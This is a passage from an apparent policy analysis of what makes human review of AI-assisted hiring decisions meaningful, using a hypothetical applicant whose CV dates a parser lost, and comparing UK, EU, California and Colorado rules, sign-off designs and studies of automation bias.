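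In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants from practices that have a discriminatory effect. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

Under the judge's distinction, a vendor that only parsed Lind's CV and ran the employer's five-year filter would seem to be supplying a tool. But the employer asked for at least five years' experience, and the software rejected Lind, who had six. The vendor cannot easily argue that it merely applied the employer's criterion when an error in its own product caused the criterion to be misapplied.

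Lind would still need a connection to a protected characteristic, and having a two-column CV is not one. Age is a more plausible connection, because older applicants tend to have had more jobs, so the parser has more chances to make a mistake. On the earlier assumptions of four fields per job, 98% accuracy and independent errors, the chance of at least one error rises from about 33% with five jobs to 55% with ten. This does not show that older applicants lose more interviews, because someone with 25 years of experience can still pass a five-year filter if the parser misses the dates of one job. An employer would have to compare how often extraction errors cause rejections in each age group.

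## What makes human involvement meaningful

Human involvement is meaningful when a person judges the applicant. Employers that use parsed records and scores often point to the person who clicks "reject" or "progress" at the end of the process, but the click shows only that someone took part. Judging the applicant depends on six conditions: information, competence, time, authority, independence and timing. All six have to hold, because more of one cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, extra time does not help a recruiter who cannot open the CV.

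### Six conditions

Suppose a tool has scored a candidate, Lind, 3.2 out of 5 because the parser lost the dates of her second job, and a recruiter has to decide whether to interview her.

Information means that the reviewer sees the evidence behind the output as well as the output. An experienced recruiter might spend ten minutes on Lind's parsed profile and have full power to invite her, but have no access to her CV. The recruiter may reason faultlessly but would still be relying on the three years' experience in the profile instead of the six on her CV.

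A competent reviewer understands both the job and the software. If Lind's second job was as a duty manager, a reviewer new to hotels may not realise that she ran the whole building at night. Another reviewer may know hotels well but wrongly believe that the parser verifies dates, and so blame Lind if the record differs from her CV.

Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence and think about it. A recruiter with three hours for 200 applications has 54 seconds for each, including opening the file. An employer can meet the other conditions partly by writing a policy, but this one requires staff hours.

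Authority means that the reviewer can change the result. A recruiter who reads the CV, sees both jobs and wants to interview Lind lacks this authority if only an administrator can reverse a rejection and the administrator never does. Even a recruiter who is allowed to override the tool may have little authority in practice. Few busy recruiters will override a recommendation if accepting it takes one click and overriding it takes a page of justification.

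Independence means that reviewers form their own view. A recruiter could have the CV, the training, an hour and the authority, but still assume that the tool is right and read the CV only for reasons to support the 3.2. This is the hardest condition to observe, because a reviewer who defers to the tool and one who happens to agree with it reject the same applicants. Crenshaw argued that Colorado's October draft penalised accuracy for this reason, since it presumed influence whenever a reviewer and a tool reached the same result. One way to tell the two reviewers apart is to ask whether any other CV with the same score could have changed the decision. If none could, the reviewer was deferring to the tool.

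Timing means that the reviewer acts before the decision takes effect. Suppose a recruiter reviews Lind's case properly on Friday, but Lind received her rejection on Monday and a colleague filled the last interview slot on Wednesday. The employer may still be able to repair some of the harm, but the recruiter's review is then an appeal against a decision that no person made.

### The UK test and the ICO's findings

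Lawmakers use these conditions for different purposes. In the UK and California, a decision with human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires oversight from employers and vendors in addition to their other duties. In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for human review.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, explains that a person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the system's output does not count as meaningful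 involvement.

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought that their tools only supported decisions. They typically told hiring managers to review scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers. It concluded that employers were, in practice, making solely automated decisions, but did not report how many. Practice elsewhere may be worse, because employers that expected criticism had little reason to volunteer. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

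In one of the ICO's examples, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager can see both the colours and the candidates' answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, although a person with the information, training and authority to review them clicked the button.

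In the ICO's second example, a tool analyses answers to interview questions and ranks the candidates. A recruiter goes through every score and profile, including the answers, weighs up the tool's recommendations and decides on each candidate. The recruiter also has access to other material, such as CVs. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The recruiter in this example reads the answers that the tool analysed. The equivalent in CV parsing is reading the CV itself, so access to the CV is not enough if the reviewer doesn't open it.

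A UK employer can make some decisions without involving a person if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give applicants information about the decision and a way to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The employer cannot skip these safeguards just because a manager clicked to approve the decision. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

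### Oversight under the AI Act

For high-risk recruitment tools, the AI Act divides responsibility between the vendor and the employer. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept output without enough checking.

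Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. An employer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A ranking tool's input is often the parsed record, so an employer that chose the parser has some responsibility for that input, although "relevant" and "representative" are looser standards than "accurate".

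Neither article requires a person to read every application. A vendor can comply by making an override possible, and an employer by appointing someone able to use it. This kind of oversight is closer to supervising a machine than to assessing an applicant. It is particularly useful in parsing because an overseer who looks across hundreds of records may notice that the parser keeps dropping dates from CVs with columns, which a recruiter reading one application at a time could easily miss.

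However, supervising the system does not replace reviewing its decisions. An employer could have a well-trained overseer with a stop button and still reject Lind without anyone considering her application. Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply to the rejection, whatever the employer had done to comply with the AI Act.

### California and Colorado

California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it alongside any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

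The third part links authority to analysis, so a manager who overrules the tool without looking at anything fails it. Lind's CV is clearly relevant information, so a recruiter who ignores it probably fails the second part.

If no human is involved, a business generally has to offer either a way to opt out of the technology or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer can refuse both if it uses the technology solely to assess ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Lind could argue that a filter does not work for that purpose if it relies on a parser that loses dates. The employer would reply that it works for nearly everyone. The rules may not apply to small firms, because they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

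The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed definition of the four. It defines meaningful human review as review by a person the employer has designated, who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, consider available and relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data used and the main factors behind it. For Lind, this information should include the parser's difficulty with columns, if the vendor has disclosed it.

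Crenshaw summarises the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and objects that the October draft of the rules demanded more. Crenshaw leaves out the conditions on primary evidence and on defaulting to the output, which are the most likely to help Lind. Without them, a trained reviewer with that authority could compare the 36 months in her record with the five-year requirement and confirm the rejection.

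The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law added conditions, some of which may have changed before the attorney general adopted the rules in November. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Management could not steer the reviewer, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Training had to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the technology used, and enough of the subject for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would be worth reading. If an applicant corrected her data, the employer had to repeat the decision process with the corrected data and send her the result.

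A review could technically meet these conditions and still miss a parsing error. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer audits the software, finds that it worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Similarly, a reviewer in Lind's case who audited only the filter would find that it had correctly rejected a record showing 36 months, so the audit has to include the parser. The draft supports this elsewhere by listing "transcription" among the ways a system may have functioned incorrectly.

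The four tests cover the conditions unevenly:

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Able to interpret output and spot anomalies | Scores and the material behind them, in the ICO's example | Output and other relevant information | Available primary evidence and facts about the tool |
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence | Able to interpret and use the output | Training |
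| Time | Not named, though "support" could include it | Not named, but a glance is too little | Not named, but analysis takes time | Not named in the definition |
| Authority | Override or reverse | Alter the decision | Make or change the decision | Approve, modify or override |
| Independence | Awareness of automation bias | No rubber-stamping | Decision based on the reviewer's analysis | No defaulting to the output |
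| Timing | While the system is in use | Before the decision takes effect | When making the decision | On request, after the decision |

None of the four definitions sets a minimum time for reviewing an application, probably because applications differ too much. Employers can therefore meet every named condition on paper while giving reviewers too many applications to read.

### Five hard cases

Some common arrangements satisfy part of these tests, or satisfy them for some applicants only.

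A recruiter who reads only the shortlisted applications may read them carefully, but nobody has reviewed the others, and those rejections are the decisions that most need it. As the red, amber and green example shows, the ICO's approach requires human involvement for every candidate, including those who score badly, so reviewing only the shortlist is not enough.

A recruiter who reads every parsed profile but never a CV is harder to classify. They exercise real judgement and may disagree with the scores, much like a manager who works from a clerk's summary. The review could be as good as any for an applicant whose record is accurate, but it is not for Lind, and the recruiter cannot tell which applicants are in her position. The arrangement should fail in Colorado, because the CV is available primary evidence. It probably fails in California too. The UK answer is less certain, but a recruiter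 who cannot see that the software has lost three years of experience has little influence over that part of the decision.

Sampling 5% of rejections tests the system but leaves the rest unreviewed. If a filter rejects 200 people, the sample contains 10. Even if the sample exposes a problem, no human has reviewed the other 190 rejections unless the employer then does so. Sampling fits the monitoring duty in Article 26 much better than the UK test.

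The recruiter who sets the filter but sees no applicant has decided only that the job needs five years' experience. The recruiter made that decision before Lind applied and could not have foreseen that her dates would go missing. The ICO reasons in the same way that people who help to configure scoring models do their work long before any decision about a candidate, so it cannot alter a particular outcome. The ICO acknowledges that employers may also use algorithms to filter on specific criteria fixed in advance, but does not say that this amounts to human involvement.

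Having a second AI system check the first can be a good record check, but it is not a decision review, because no person has considered the applicant. If the second system flags 30 disagreements and a recruiter reads those 30 CVs, the recruiter is involved in only those 30 decisions. Colorado's adopted rules go further. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in a human review that an applicant has requested. Read strictly, this could stop a reviewer from using the parsed profile as well as from asking a chatbot for a second opinion, so the safe course is for the reviewer to read the CV itself.

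### A reviewer for everyone, or a tested rule and an appeal

None of the four laws requires a person to review every applicant in all cases. The ICO insists on human involvement for every candidate when an employer relies on that involvement to stay outside the rules on automated decisions. Such an employer could instead choose automation with safeguards. The choice is narrower in the EU, where the GDPR allows solely automated decisions of this kind only on limited grounds. Where employers have a choice, they and applicants disagree about which option is better.

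Employers have a reasonable case for using a fixed rule and allowing appeals. A rule applies to everyone in the same way, while a recruiter may be more generous at certain times of day or to applicants from a familiar university. An employer can also test a rule on past applications and fix it, which is much harder to do with a recruiter's instincts. Some reviews also seem pointless. If the job legally requires a nursing licence and the applicant has none, a review can't change the outcome. Crenshaw similarly argues that fixed cut-offs exercise no discretion of their own and should fall outside Colorado's law.

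Applicants can reply that an appeal helps only those who know they have grounds for one. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, master's student Kerry Thornhill argues that besides an invitation to appeal, affected people need to be able to identify the reasons for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. Lind can do neither if her rejection email gives no reason.

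Appeals also come late. In Colorado, an employer has 30 days to explain an adverse decision and, according to Staney, 45 days to complete a human review after the applicant asks for one. Even if Lind asked for a review on the day the explanation arrived, she could wait 75 days from her rejection, and someone else may have the job by then.

The employer can also limit how much review it offers, because the statute requires review only where commercially reasonable. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law listed factors to weigh, including the harm and whether it is reversible, the value of looking at primary evidence, the employer's size, the cost, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The employer had the burden of showing, with specific evidence, that a review was unreasonable. The draft also presumed that a review was reasonable when the harm was a severe and irreversible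 denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Losing one job interview would probably not qualify. Lind would still have a good case on the other factors, since her CV is already on file and takes a few minutes to read.

Much depends on the design of the appeal. Suppose a filter rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants, 20 of them because of parsing errors. If the rejection email gives no reason, assume 5% of rejected applicants appeal, whether or not their records are wrong. If the email states the total experience on record, assume half of the 20 notice the mistake and appeal, along with 5% of the other 180. Assume also that each appeal takes ten minutes and finds any error, that retyping dates takes one minute per applicant and finds 95% of the errors, and that reading the full CV takes four minutes and finds 80%.

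| Arrangement | Staff time | Wrongly rejected applicants found |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal, no reason given | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 of 20 |
| Appeal, total experience stated | 3 hours 10 minutes | 10 of 20 |
| Dates retyped for everyone the filter rejects | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 of 20 |
| Full reading of every rejected CV | 13 hours 20 minutes | 16 of 20 |

The figures are assumptions, but the ranking is plausible. For a factual cut-off, limited staff time is best spent on a record check for everyone the filter rejects, followed by a decision review for anyone who asks. The full reading finds fewer parsing errors in this example, but it is the only method that could identify an applicant with 58 months' experience who was so well suited to the job that the employer should have waived the rule.

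This solution does not work for scores, because correcting Lind's record removes only one possible reason for a bad score. An employer that rejects people by score must either have someone consider each of them or accept that the decisions are automated and offer a proper appeal.

Employers that rely on a "well-tested rule" also need to test how it works with the parser. A five-year filter will pass every test on accurate records, because comparing two numbers is easy. For the test that matters to Lind, the employer would run real CVs, including some with columns, through the parser and the filter together and count how many qualified people it would have rejected.

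## What a reviewer's sign-off confirms

Testing the parser and the filter together shows an employer how many applicants these tools would wrongly reject, but not whether anyone caught a particular error. For that, employers rely on sign-off, a recorded act by which a named reviewer confirms a record or a decision. The simplest form is a button marked "Confirm" under the applicant's profile. If a recruiter clicks it under Lind's, the log records the recruiter's name and the time, but what the recruiter confirmed may be unclear.

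### Three statements behind one button

By signing off, the recruiter may mean only "I opened this record". That would be true even if Lind's profile was on the screen for just two seconds, and the software can log it automatically.

"These fields match the CV" commits the recruiter to much more. The recruiter must have compared the two and found nothing on the CV that the record lacks. In Lind's case the statement is false, and anyone with her CV can prove it. The statement also needs to specify which fields it covers, because a recruiter who checked only the dates should not have to vouch for 20 fields.

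"I have judged this applicant" means the recruiter has considered whether Lind could do the job and can explain their conclusion. No document can prove the statement false, so an employer that wants to rely on it needs other evidence.

When sign-off is a single button, people can easily assume that a colleague checked more than they did. Suppose an assistant glances at Lind's profile on Monday, sees two jobs and an email address, and clicks "Confirm" to clear it from the queue. On Thursday, a hiring manager sees the confirmation, assumes the assistant checked the dates, and rejects Lind based on the total of three years of experience. The assistant had assumed the manager would read the CV.

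A single "Confirm" button also creates a problem for a careful recruiter who has read Lind's CV and wants to interview her, but has no time to correct her record. The recruiter must either endorse the wrong dates or delay the interview. With separate questions, the recruiter can answer no to "Do the dates match the CV?" and yes to "Should she progress?" Each question should also allow "I can't tell", such as when a scan is too faint to read.

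### Clicks, fields and reasons

In a 2013 hospital trial, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned about 4,000 clinicians to different versions of a system for ordering drugs and tests, to see which best prevented orders for the wrong patient. Asking clinicians to confirm the patient's identity with a click cut these errors by about 16%, while asking them to type the patient's initials, sex and age cut them by about 40%. People are more likely to notice a mistake if they have to produce the information themselves than if they only click to confirm it.

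An employer can get some of this benefit by asking reviewers to confirm each field that decides the outcome, such as the dates of each job and the total. Empty fields need particular care because a reviewer can tick a box beside a blank without thinking. The employer can replace the tick box with the question "Does the CV give dates for this job?", which the reviewer has to look at the CV to answer. Lind's CV clearly does give them.

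Employers can also require reviewers to give a written reason. A recruiter could paste "not enough experience" under Lind's name without opening her CV, since it could apply to hundreds of applicants. To write "two jobs, 2016–18 and 2021–23, neither in a hotel", the recruiter would have to read it. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law made a similar distinction for reviews requested by rejected applicants, requiring reasons specific to the evidence rather than a recital of the system's general logic. Reviewers should have to give a short reason whether they accept or override the software's recommendation, or they will learn that agreeing is less work.

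Making the declaration more solemn is unlikely to help. A 2012 paper reported that people gave more honest information if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. Its authors later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

### Blocks, second reviewers and batches

A stricter design prevents recruiters from rejecting a candidate until they have opened the CV. This guarantees that the CV was on the screen, though a recruiter in a hurry can close it without reading it. The block must also cover automatic rejections, or Lind's rejection will go out before any recruiter sees it.

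Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a block of this kind in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. When a clinician tried to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously, the system nearly always refused the order. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. A block on rejections is less dangerous, but it still needs an exception for corrupted files that nobody can open. The log should record each use of the exception, because recruiters could otherwise use it to avoid reading CVs.

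A second reviewer seems an obvious safeguard. If each reviewer working alone would miss 20% of wrong records, two independent reviewers would both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if the second simply accepts the first one's answer half the time, the figure is

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%

A study of nurses checking children's medicines suggests that double checks are rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 3,563 doses that an Australian hospital required two nurses to check. The nurses worked independently for only 1% of them. For more than 90%, one nurse told the other what to expect, and these joint checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. The second reviewer of a CV should therefore not see the first reviewer's answers until both have finished. Even then, both may make the same mistake if the screen highlights the wrong dates.

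Batch approval lets a recruiter select, say, 150 applicants and reject them all with one click. The log then contains 150 sign-offs with the same name and time. Batch approval can be reasonable for a record check if the records were checked earlier, for example if reviewers had retyped everyone's dates and the software had found no mismatches. The recruiter is then confirming the result of that comparison. The sign-offs don't count as 150 judgements of applicants unless the recruiter made and recorded those judgements before the click.

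### Warnings that people stop noticing

All these designs interrupt the reviewer, and people get used to interruptions. In a 2006 review of research on drug-safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many were irrelevant to the patient, so the clinicians were often right to override them, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that, among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit.

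People habituate less to some designs than to others. In an online experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) showed people the same pop-up box repeatedly, then changed the text in one part of it. With an ordinary box, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after few. There was no such fall with two versions that made people interact with the text that would change. This supports asking a reviewer to type Lind's start date, or at least to click on it in the CV, instead of showing another box that says "Are you sure?" The task was artificial and short, so the result is weaker evidence about a recruiter who does this for months.

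Employers can also show recruiters fewer warnings. Suppose 1,000 records have 3,000 empty fields in total, and the software warns about each one. If 40 of those warnings point to an error that could change who gets an interview, about 99 in every 100 are harmless, and recruiters will learn to dismiss them. If the software warns only when a missing date could reverse the result of the experience filter, it might show 100 warnings, including the same 40.

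### Answering before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think a problem through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis. For hiring, the most useful version has reviewers give their own answer before they see the software's.

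*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this version and two others with 199 people recruited online, who had to swap an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions significantly more than explaining the suggestions did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought, so some recruiters may benefit more than others.

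Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's may protect people from bad recommendations but also make them resist good ones. In a small study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer overall.

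In Lind's case, a recruiter would read her CV, choose "interview", "reject" or "unsure", and only then see her score of 3.2. If the log showed that the recruiter changed "interview" to "reject" a few seconds later, the score would probably be the reason. The design works only if the recruiter starts from the CV, not the parsed profile.

Doing this for every applicant takes as long as reading every CV. An employer could instead do it for a random 20 of 200 applicants and compare the recruiters' first answers with the tool's. At four minutes per applicant, this takes 80 minutes.

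### What a useful record holds

Employers have tended to record how fast they hire but little about their reasoning, according to Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years.

The August draft of Colorado's rules listed what an employer would have to keep after a meaningful human review:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- timestamps for the review
- the primary evidence available, including anything the applicant supplied
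- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification

The list covered reviews that a rejected applicant had requested, not routine checks when a CV arrives. The adopted rules may differ, so an employer should check them before treating the list as binding. Staney confirms that the adopted rules keep some neighbouring provisions, such as the 10-day deadline for acknowledging a request. Even if the rules don't require the list, an employer will need such records to rebut the presumption of material influence.

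The draft's list covers the evidence available to the reviewer but omits what the reviewer used. Lind's CV would count as available even if it was one click away and nobody opened it. Thornhill's comment, published by Contestability, proposes making a record, at the time of the decision, of what the reviewer considered. Timing matters because a recruiter who writes a justification three weeks later, after a complaint, will remember the result better than the reasoning and may invent a good reason without meaning to.

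A useful record for Lind would have two separate entries. The record check would list the CV file, the version of the parsed record, the fields the reviewer compared and any corrections. The decision review would show which documents the reviewer opened, whether they saw the score before answering, what they decided and why. Thornhill's example of a usable reason is four recorded months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve. "36 recorded months against a requirement of 60" would be just as clear, and both Lind and the next reviewer would know exactly what to check.

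### Time, edits and overrides

Once the log exists, employers will want to use it to measure reviewers. Time per record is the easiest measure, but it can only show that a reviewer didn't check a record properly, not that they did. Eight seconds is too short to compare 20 fields with a CV. If a record was open for eight minutes, the reviewer may have read it carefully or been away from their desk.

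The edit rate is the share of fields that reviewers change. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the parser is excellent or that nobody is checking its output. A high rate is ambiguous too, since recruiters may spend their time on edits that don't affect a candidate's chances, such as changing "Mgr" to "Manager".

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, has the same weakness. If reviewers never override a correct recommendation, then

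override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers catch

A reviewer who corrects 1.6% of extracted fields could be catching 80% of the errors from a tool that gets 2% of fields wrong, or 8% of the errors from a tool that gets 20% wrong. How often a reviewer agrees with the tool therefore doesn't show whether they checked carefully.

An employer can tell the two cases apart by planting known errors. Airports routinely do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener about them. For parsing, the employer could give old CVs invented names, delete the dates of one job from some of the records, attach dates to the wrong job in others, and mix them into the queue. The table compares two employers with the same override rate, each with 1,000 real recommendations and 50 planted errors.

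| | Accurate system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations left | 4 | 184 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

An employer sees only the overrides and the planted errors, but it can estimate the total number of wrong recommendations by dividing the 16 overrides by the catch rate, which gives 16 / 0.8 = 20 in one case and 16 / 0.08 = 200 in the other. These estimates are rough. Catching 40 of 50 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate from about 67% to 89%. The estimates also assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but an employer will find it easier to invent obvious mistakes than subtle ones.

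Planting too many errors also distorts the measurement, because people are better at finding things that appear more often. In the accurate system, 50 planted errors raise the share of wrong cases from 2% to almost 7%. Adding a few each week for several months would affect the reviewers less. Staff should know that the employer plants errors, and the invented applicants must never take an interview slot from a real one.

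Planted errors are much better for testing a record check than a decision review. Reviewers can agree that a job's dates are missing from a record, but two good recruiters may disagree about whether a candidate deserves an interview. The closest equivalent for a decision review is to give a very low score to an invented applicant who is clearly qualified and see whether anyone overrides it.

If employers set a quota instead, such as overriding at least 10% of recommendations, the override rate would no longer be evidence about the reviewers or the system. The attentive reviewers in the table made 16 overrides and would need 100. At most four of the other 84 could correct errors they had missed, so they would have to reverse at least 80 correct recommendations. The inattentive reviewers could meet the quota by picking 100 applicants at random, which would correct about 20 errors by luck and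 reverse about 80 correct recommendations. Both employers would report a rate of 10%.

Colorado's rules give employers a reason to want overrides in their records, though they set no quota. Decisions that differ from the system's output help rebut the presumption, and the August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a requested review was meaningful. An employer that also kept the results of planted-error tests would have better evidence, because those results do not depend on how often the system is wrong.

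### Who takes the blame

A named sign-off also makes it easy to blame the reviewer for an error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after losing reliable speed readings and the pilots suddenly had to deal with a confusing emergency.

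The same could happen with Lind's dates. Suppose a recruiter has 54 seconds per application, no training on how the parser fails, and a button labelled "I confirm that these fields match the CV". When Lind complains, the vendor can say it told customers to check the output, and the employer can say a member of staff did so. Only the recruiter has signed a false statement. Data protection law and Colorado's statute still place the legal duties on the employer, but it can discipline the recruiter and leave the workload unchanged.

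Recruiters may not know that this is part of their job. Staney cites a survey of nearly 5,000 workers in which 59% of those using several AI systems said managing them had become a meaningful part of their work. Only 24% said it appeared in their job description or performance goals.

A reviewer who has to sign off on extracted data can also refuse to. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot lawfully release a batch of medicine for sale until a named expert, the Qualified Person, certifies it. Because the expert is personally responsible, they can refuse to certify a batch when the tests are incomplete. Similarly, a recruiter who has to state that a candidate's extracted data matches the CV has a good reason to ask for the CV and the time to read it, which an anonymous approval in a shared queue would not give them.

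Unlike most recruiters, the Qualified Person has recognised qualifications and a role defined by law, and can stop the product by refusing to sign. If a recruiter refuses, a manager may give the queue to someone faster. Sign-off therefore gives reviewers real standing only if refusing is a normal option and has an effect. The screen needs a button for "I have not been able to check this", which pauses the candidate's rejection and does not count against the reviewer. Managers should also sign for the conditions they control, one for the five-year rule and the choice of parser, and another for the number of applications per hour.

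Suppose a recruiter has three hours for 200 applications and needs four minutes to read each one properly. They can sign off 45 and mark the other 155 as unchecked. Those 155 applicants wait for an answer, and the manager who set the workload has to find another 10 hours and 20 minutes of staff time or admit that nobody will review their applications.

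## Whether reviewers disagree with the system in practice

A recruiter with the time, the CV and the authority to refuse still has to notice that the software is wrong and say so. Several studies have measured how often people in hiring do this. Most tested recommendations about candidates, so they offer only indirect evidence about parsing errors like Lind's lost dates.

### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

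Agreeing with software is often sensible. If a parser calculates total experience correctly for 98 applicants in 100, and nobody filters on that field, checking every total may not be worth the effort. A recruiter with automation bias, however, checks too little and may accept the output even when other evidence contradicts it. An example is a recruiter who has Lind's CV open, with January 2021 in plain view, and still rejects her for having three years' experience.

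Green (2021) describes two kinds of error in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as the recruiter with the open CV does. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the recruiter might never look for the dates of Lind's second job because the parser shows no warning about it.

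People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, by rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement. Suppose a tool recommends interviewing or rejecting each of 100 applicants and is right about 90. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation gets 90 right. One who overrides ten recommendations, six of them wrong, gets 90 + 6 − 4 = 92. If only three of the ten were wrong, the result would be 90 + 3 − 7 = 86, which is worse than not reviewing. Overrides increase the number of correct decisions only if more than half of them correct a mistake. An employer might accept a lower share when the override changes a rejection to an interview, because an unnecessary interview usually does less harm than losing a good candidate.

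Reviewers can perform worse when the software is better. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that as AI improves, the people overseeing it have more incentive to stop thinking and follow it. Summarising the results for recruiters, Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. Reviewers might therefore be less likely to open Lind's CV if the parser is very accurate.

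### The University of Washington experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racially biased recommendations. They recruited American adults online and obtained usable data from 528. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which the CVs signalled through names and membership of student and cultural groups. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth had a CV written for a different job, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose that person.

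Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had made up to simulate an AI. One set was neutral and recommended one White candidate and one non-White candidate. Another was moderately biased, based on how often three real language models had favoured White candidates, or on the reverse of that rate. The last was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

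Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the software favoured White candidates, and how often two of a participant's three choices were White.

| Recommendations | Software, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | Software, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
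| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices did not differ significantly from the software's under moderate bias, and they resisted a little under severe bias. The researchers' widely quoted figure of "up to 90%" comes from severe bias in high-paid jobs, where about nine in ten choices favoured whichever group the software preferred. Norton (2026) applied this figure to recruiters in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but the participants were members of the public, who most often reported having a small amount of hiring experience.

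Participants also had a reasonable basis for following the software. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant with no strong preference could use the recommendation to break a tie. Each choice was defensible, and because the discrimination appeared only across many vacancies, a conscientious reviewer of a single vacancy would have had little chance of seeing it.

Distrusting the AI's recommendations only partly protected people from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-paid jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were 45% less likely to favour those candidates than they were without AI.

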